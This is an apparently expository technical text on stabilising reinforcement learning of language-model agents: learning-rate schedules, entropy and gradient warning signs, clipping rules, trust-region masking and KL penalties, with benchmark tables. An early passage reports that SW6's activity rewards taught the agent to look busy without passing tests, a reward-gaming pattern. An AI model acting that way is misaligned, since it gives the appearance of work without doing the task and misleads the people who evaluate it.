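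Verma blames SW5's collapse on holding the learning rate constant while entropy fell. SW6 is weak evidence for this, because it changed the schedule, the learning rate, the clipping, the drift penalty and the number of turns all at once. Although Verma recommends one change per run and presents the series that way, SW3 also changed several settings, and the book elsewhere calls SW2 a "fix-bundle". The series therefore shows which combinations of settings avoided collapse, but not which individual change prevented it.

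SW6 also shows that a stable reward curve can accompany poor test results. Its average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, but only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. Much of the reward came from activity such as running commands and producing edits. These rewards prevented dead groups but, in Verma's view, taught the agent to look busy.

Verma concludes that this model solved too few of these tasks for reinforcement learning to build on. A 9-billion-parameter model did improve at software repair when Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained it with stage rewards, but it already fixed 44% of the faults in their benchmark before training.

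### Published learning rates and schedules

| Source | What it trained | Learning rate | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, SW1 | 14B coding agent | 10⁻⁵ | Not given |
| Verma, later 14B runs | 14B coding agent | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Cosine decay in SW6 |
| Xie and colleagues | 4B model on mathematics and code | 10⁻⁶ | Not given |
| Song and colleagues | 1B to 8B models on mathematics | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | Constant |

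Cosine decay lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve to near zero. The developer must choose the length of the run in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows when training will become unstable.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, base the learning-rate schedule on the model's behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, and a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 300 with a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$. A constant rate of $10^{-7}$ kept training stable but made early learning much slower. In the run that collapsed, the average response length had suddenly tripled at around step 100.

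Their schedule keeps the initial learning rate until 1.8 times the step at which this surge occurs. It halves the rate then and after each further period of the same length, down to a minimum of a tenth of the initial value. If the surge occurs at step 100 and the initial rate is $10^{-6}$, the rate falls to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ at step 180, $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ at step 360, $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ at step 540 and the minimum of $10^{-7}$ at step 720. The schedule stabilised training and raised the best validation score for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

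The factor of 1.8 comes from experience with two models of one family. A surge in length may also be less informative for agents, whose rollouts can grow because they have started using tools properly or moved on to harder tasks.

Much smaller networks can use far higher rates. In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026), Riesen and von Niederhäusern trained a controller with two layers of 64 units to choose a sequence of operations for a frozen language model. They lowered its learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. They suspect that sensitivity to the learning rate explains some of the variation between their runs, since one schedule may not suit every task.

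### Warning signs

Falling entropy was an early sign of trouble in SW1, but entropy also falls as a policy improves. Verma once stopped a run on a mathematics task at around step 50 because its entropy was low, but after the run resumed, its validation score rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.653 at step 70. Verma now responds to low entropy alone by saving a checkpoint and investigating, and stops a run only if the rewards have also lost their spread and the score on held-out tasks has stopped improving.

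Entropy can also rise too far. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), sudden increases in entropy coincided with surges in the gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) and growing differences between the training policy and the policy that generated the data. Those differences can arise even without stale data, because generation and training usually run on different software that calculates slightly different probabilities.

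A rising gradient norm is suspicious because the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model learns the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise before their training collapsed as growing noise. The trend within a run is more informative than any fixed threshold, since Xie and colleagues' two runs learned equally well with gradient norms that differed by a factor of 7.6.

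The average divergence from the data-generating policy can be small even when individual tokens diverge sharply. *LongCat-Next* describes single tokens with a probability above 0.4 under the generating software but only about 0.01 under the training software, while the other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001. A developer should therefore also track the largest difference in each batch.

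These signals are of limited use because they appear late. When Xie and colleagues trained a second model with 32 updates per batch, the divergence between the model and the policy that generated its data jumped to nearly 100 times the median at around steps 88 to 92 and again at steps 125 and 126. These jumps coincided with the downturns in reward, so they gave little warning. Song and colleagues measured how closely the direction of each gradient matched that of the previous one. Near the stability boundary, this measure looked normal until shortly before the collapse.

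## Limits on how far one update may move the policy

Because the warning signs of collapse come late, most algorithms also limit each update in advance. The usual limit is PPO's clipping range for the importance ratio, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. In the first update on fresh data, every ratio is 1 apart from small software differences, so clipping does nothing. Clipping matters in later updates on the same batch and on stale data.

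### Where the gradient vanishes

Without clipping, an update pushes a token's log-probability with a strength equal to the ratio times the advantage. The table shows the strength of the push with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| Importance ratio | Push with advantage +1 | Push with advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |

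A token's gradient becomes zero when its probability ratio rises above 1.2 with a positive advantage or falls below 0.8 with a negative one. These limits are not strict, because a large step can move the ratio well past them before the gradient becomes zero.

A higher upper bound mainly helps rare tokens. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that upper clipping limits the rise in a token's probability to a fixed fraction of its old value. With a bound of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. A bound of 1.28 lets the rare token reach 0.0128, and a bound of 5 lets it reach 0.05. The rare token may begin an action that the agent seldom tries but needs to finish the task.

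Whether the upper or lower limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage, not its size, so an intermediate reward changes which limit applies only if it changes the sign. In the earlier example of a click on the right shoe in a failed attempt, the combined advantage was positive with normalised rewards, so clipping would limit how much more likely the click could become. With raw rewards the combined advantage was negative, so clipping would limit how much less likely the click could become.

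### Tokens, turns and rollouts

An algorithm can also compute one ratio for a longer stretch of text. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \rho_t\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\rho_t$ the ratio of token $t$. Averaging cancels most of the differences between tokens, so the range has to be much narrower. For GSPO on ALFWorld, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, used 0.997 to 1.004.

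Suppose a rollout has 20 turns of 100 tokens each. The table compares the three units in two invented cases.

| Unit and range | Failed rollout: one token at 0.01, the rest at 1 | Successful rollout: every token at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Token, 0.8 to 1.2 | Drops that token | Drops nothing |
| Turn, 0.997 to 1.004 | Ratio 0.955, drops that turn | Ratio 1.01, drops every turn |
| Rollout, 0.997 to 1.004 | Ratio 0.998, drops nothing | Ratio 1.01, drops the rollout |

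The token limit misses a small shift shared by all tokens, even though that shift makes a whole turn 2.7 times as likely. The rollout limit misses a sharp change in one action token because the other 1,999 tokens dilute it. The turn limit catches both, but it also discards 99 unchanged tokens along with the one that changed.

Papers use "sequence-level" for more than one of these units. In mathematics tasks, the sequence is usually the whole answer. ARLArena splits each rollout into single turns before the update, so its sequence-level clipping limits each turn separately.

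### Tolerant clipping in ARLArena

Wang and colleagues compared clipping rules on ALFWorld, WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and mathematics problems that the model could use Python to solve. They used versions of Qwen3-4B. Except in mathematics, the model had first learned from high-scoring rollouts in the same environment.

Two of the rules are tolerant, meaning that they keep some gradient even for tokens far outside the usual range. CISPO caps the multiplier, at 1.2 in most of these runs, but sets no effective lower bound. SAPO weakens the push smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1. With the settings used here, the push works out as follows:

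| Rule | Advantage +1, ratio 1.5 | Advantage −1, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clipping | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| SAPO | 1.41 | −0.47 |

The next table gives success rates after training. For mathematics, it gives the share of AIME problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, clipping per token | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
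| SAPO, tolerant | 25.2% | 52.1% | 30.3% | 45.0% |
| CISPO, tolerant | 54.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GSPO, clipping per turn | 78.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 51.3% |

On ALFWorld, both tolerant methods learned faster than GRPO and GSPO at first, then collapsed around step 130. Gradient norms and the divergence from earlier policies exploded, and the share of correctly formatted actions dropped sharply. GSPO improved gradually and stayed stable.

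The damage depends on the task and model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SAPO fell to 1.9% on ALFWorld but reached 74.5% on WebShop, about the same as GRPO's 74.0%. GSPO scored well above GRPO on both tasks. The tables give one figure per setting and no variation between seeds, so small differences mean little, but the failures on ALFWorld and Sokoban are large.

### Failed turns that the policy has already abandoned

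To find out why SAPO collapsed, Wang and colleagues sorted the training data by the sign of the advantage, the importance ratio and the policy's entropy. During the collapse, more and more tokens fell outside the standard range, and most of them had negative advantages and low ratios. Turns with these two features also suddenly accounted for most of the policy's divergence from its starting point, while entropy made less difference.

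A low ratio means that the policy has already become less likely to produce the text. Standard clipping stops lowering the probability at that point, whereas a tolerant rule keeps lowering it. Lowering one response's probability raises the probability of other responses, and the update does not ensure that those are good.

The remedy is a mask that removes a turn from the update if its advantage is negative and

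$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)} > \delta$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)$ and $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ are the old and current probabilities of token $o_t$ in its context, and $\delta$ is a threshold. This is the same as requiring $s < e^{-\delta}$, so the mask in effect adds GSPO's lower limit to the tolerant methods.

| Change, tested on ALFWorld | CISPO | SAPO |
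|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 25.2% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 38.5% | 48.1% |
| Larger batch per update | 21.6% | 64.3% |
| Mask on failed turns with low ratios | 78.9% | 76.9% |

The mask brought both methods close to GSPO's 78.6%. This result supports the diagnosis better than the sorted data, which could have shown a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

The right width for the clipping range is hard to guess. Narrowing GSPO's range from the order of 0.01 to the order of 0.001 raised success on ALFWorld by 3.4 points, but narrowing it by another factor of ten lowered success by 9.9 points.

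Wang and colleagues then combined per-turn clipping with GiGPO's step-level credit and the removal of dead groups. This method, SAMPO, reached 92.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 81.1% for GiGPO alone. Removing dead groups without the other two changes had lowered GRPO's result from 62.4% to 49.6%. Many early groups failed entirely because of formatting errors, and the model had been learning the correct format from differences in their format penalties. Better credit and a tighter limit on updates therefore seem to complement each other, although the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

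### Relaxed clipping on very stale data

Standard clipping also has a drawback, which becomes clear when the data are very old. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, generated enough answers at once for 1,024 updates, instead of the usual four or so. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range as the policy changed, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned well at first and then collapsed.

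The collapse again involved negative advantages and low ratios, but Tian and colleagues traced it to particular tokens. They labeled a token a trigger if it had a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. Masking only the non-trigger tokens after the first trigger prevented the collapse, while masking only the triggers did not.

Their explanation is that token-level GRPO doesn't account for how likely the policy is to reach the current point in the text. Suppose a failed answer contains a step whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00005, and a later token still has a probability ratio of 0.9. That step gets a push of only −0.0001, while the later token gets −0.9. The current policy would write the text leading up to the later token about 10,000 times less often than the old policy did, so the update changes the model's behaviour in a situation it would almost never reach. Clipping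 doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the later token's own ratio, which is close to 1.

The μ-GRPO method keeps the wide range of 0 to 5 but drops a failed answer entirely if it contains a trigger. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The results in the two stale-data columns come from training for four rounds of 1,024 updates.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, stale data | μ-GRPO, stale data | Training time, first column against μ-GRPO |
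|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 and 18.6 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 and 18.1 hours |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 and 12.4 hours |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 and 25.9 hours |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 and 51.3 hours |

μ-GRPO roughly matched ordinary GRPO in less time, except on Qwen3-8B, where it lost two points but took less than half as long. The mask removed only 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average. Even so, the method still needs an upper bound. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 47.3% with a bound of 3, 48.0% with 5 and 47.8% with 10, but 43.6% with none.

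These runs used the same learning rate as some runs that Song and colleagues saw collapse at a staleness of only 8 to 32 updates, so the boundary they found does not hold in every set-up. Tian and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, but in an agent rollout the text after a trigger may include many turns. ARLArena's mask removes only the turn whose ratio is low and keeps the later ones, which may be just as unlikely under the current policy. It is not yet known whether keeping those turns harms agent training.

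### Training without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues set no limit on how far an update could move the policy when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and performance fell sharply.

The rewards here were coin flips, unrelated to whether an answer was correct, and this was not an agent task. The early rise is therefore no evidence that removing clipping helps a model learn from a useful reward. Coin-flip rewards do make it easier to see the update rule's own effect. With a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training without clipping did not explode and often raised accuracy, while training with clipping sometimes lowered it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of that model's tokens. It may not matter for most of a run and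 still prevent severe damage in a few updates.

A developer can also replace clipping with a smoother limit. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, subtract a quadratic penalty from the objective:

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2$$

With $A = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the slope of this objective with respect to the ratio $\rho$ is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −1.5 at 1.5. Standard clipping gives a token no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, while this objective pushes the ratio back down toward 1.2. It also raises the ratios of tokens with negative advantages when they fall below 0.8. Tokens of this kind were involved in the collapses described above.

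Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, making up to 16 passes over each batch. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The quadratic penalty kept training stable for longer and gave similar accuracy, though rewards rose more slowly at first. They did not test the penalty on agents.

### Dropping whole sequences

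The theory behind these limits concerns how far the true change in expected reward can differ from the change that the training objective predicts. The objective estimates the new policy's performance from text that the old policy wrote. Even small differences between the two policies at each token make their texts diverge more as they get longer, so errors in the estimate accumulate.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, set out the classical bound. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the policies at any token, measured as total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). By token $t$, the preceding text can differ by up to $(t-1)d$, and the effect of the policy change at that token is itself proportional to $d$. Adding up over $T$ tokens gives

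$$|\text{error}| \le 4d^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1) = 2T(T-1)\,d^2 \le T(T-1)\,D$$

where $D$ is the largest KL divergence at any token, another measure of the difference between two distributions. With $D = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. If the maximum reward is 1, the second figure guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, the best of which brings 1,677 down to 4.1 under favourable assumptions. That is a large improvement but still more than the maximum reward.

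Clipping individual tokens can't restore the guarantee, because the bound depends on the distance between the policies, and removing a token's gradient doesn't change that distance. Clipping also puts no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative. If the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and a negative advantage makes that token's gradient 900 times its normal size.

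Trust Region Masking drops an entire sequence if the divergence between the policies at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not bring the policies closer together. Their main guarantee requires the divergence to be within the threshold in every situation the policy can reach, in which case the mask would have nothing to remove. In practice, the mask removes unreliable gradients, and the share of sequences it accepts indicates whether the guarantee could apply. Li and colleagues recommend keeping that share above 70%. In their mathematics runs with Qwen3-8B, training was stable with the mask but deteriorated with PPO's clipping.

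Long rollouts make the 70% target difficult to meet. Suppose each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. The mask then keeps 90% of rollouts with 1,000 tokens, 66% of those with 4,096, and 37% of those with 10,000. If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, 34% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success before masking. If each rollout has 10,000 tokens, only 14% of groups contain one after masking.

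The mask can also distort learning by removing a group's only success after the algorithm has computed the advantages. The update from that group then only discourages what the agent did. The masks in ARLArena and μ-GRPO avoid this because they apply only to negative advantages. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length, but their experiments did not include agents that rarely succeed.

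### A clipping range that depends on the intermediate reward

A²TGPO uses the intermediate reward to set the clipping range for each turn. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, start from information gain, the rise in the probability of the right answer after a search. They normalise it among turns with the same number in rollouts of the same question. They then compute one importance ratio per turn, as a geometric mean, and multiply the width of its range by

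$$c_k = 1 + \beta\,\big(2\sigma(g_k) - 1\big)$$

where $g_k$ is the normalised gain of turn $k$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the width can vary.

Suppose the normal range is 0.997 to 1.004 and $\beta = 0.5$. A search with a normalised gain of +1.41 gets a factor of 1.30, which widens the range to 0.9961 to 1.0052. A search with a gain of −1.41 gets a factor of 0.70, which narrows the range to 0.9979 to 1.0028. The intermediate reward therefore affects both the advantage and how far the policy may move. If the reward is misleading, both effects favour the wrong turn.

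The wider range applies to decreases in probability as well as increases. In a group where three of four attempts succeed, the failed one has a final-reward advantage of −1.73. If its only search had the best gain, the total advantage is −0.32, and the policy has extra room to make that good search less likely. If the search had the worst gain, the total is −3.14, but the policy has less room to make it less likely. Restricting strongly negative updates might help stability, given what ARLArena found, but it is an odd way to correct a bad search.

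The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions that require several facts.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | Best other method | A²TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.8% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2% | 43.1% | 43.5% | 45.8% |

On three sets of simpler questions, A²TGPO beat the best other method by 0.1 to 1.6 points. In an ablation with the 4-billion-parameter model on the harder questions, comparing turns by number and rescaling their summed gains raised the score from IGPO's 44.9% to 46.7%, and the variable clipping range added another 1.4 points. The gains are consistent but small, and these search tasks are much shorter than most ALFWorld rollouts.

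GSPO did no better than GRPO overall here, although it was far ahead in two of ARLArena's agent tasks. The difference may come from the unit to which the limit applies. Chen, Zong and colleagues contrast their limit per turn with GSPO's limit per sequence, whereas ARLArena's version of GSPO applied its limit per turn. The tasks and starting models also differed, so this is only weak evidence that a limit per turn works better for agents.

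### The KL penalty

Clipping only limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the latest data, so many small moves can still add up to a large one. A KL penalty limits the total movement by subtracting from the objective a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and a fixed reference, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

Many recent recipes leave out the KL penalty. Tian and colleagues do so "following prior work", and Çağatan and colleagues set it to zero for mathematics, as do Wang and colleagues. The penalty requires running a second model, and it discourages all large changes in behaviour, including those training is meant to produce. If a program checks the final answer, the policy is also less likely to drift towards outputs that merely score well with a learned reward model.

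That last reason is weaker for a developer who uses a judge or a learned predictor for intermediate rewards. In chat training with a learned reward model, Çağatan and colleagues found that removing the penalty lowered an instruction-following score from 47.0 to 44.1 with clipping, and from 55.6 to 54.2 with their quadratic objective. Scores on another chat benchmark rose slightly.

Experiments with agents also favour a small penalty in some cases. While preparing their ALFWorld set-up, Wang and colleagues found that adding one to GRPO raised the success rate by 18 points, and they kept it at a weight of 0.01 for all tasks except mathematics. Raising the weight to 0.05 helped SAPO but hurt CISPO, and neither method came close to the result with the mask on failed turns.
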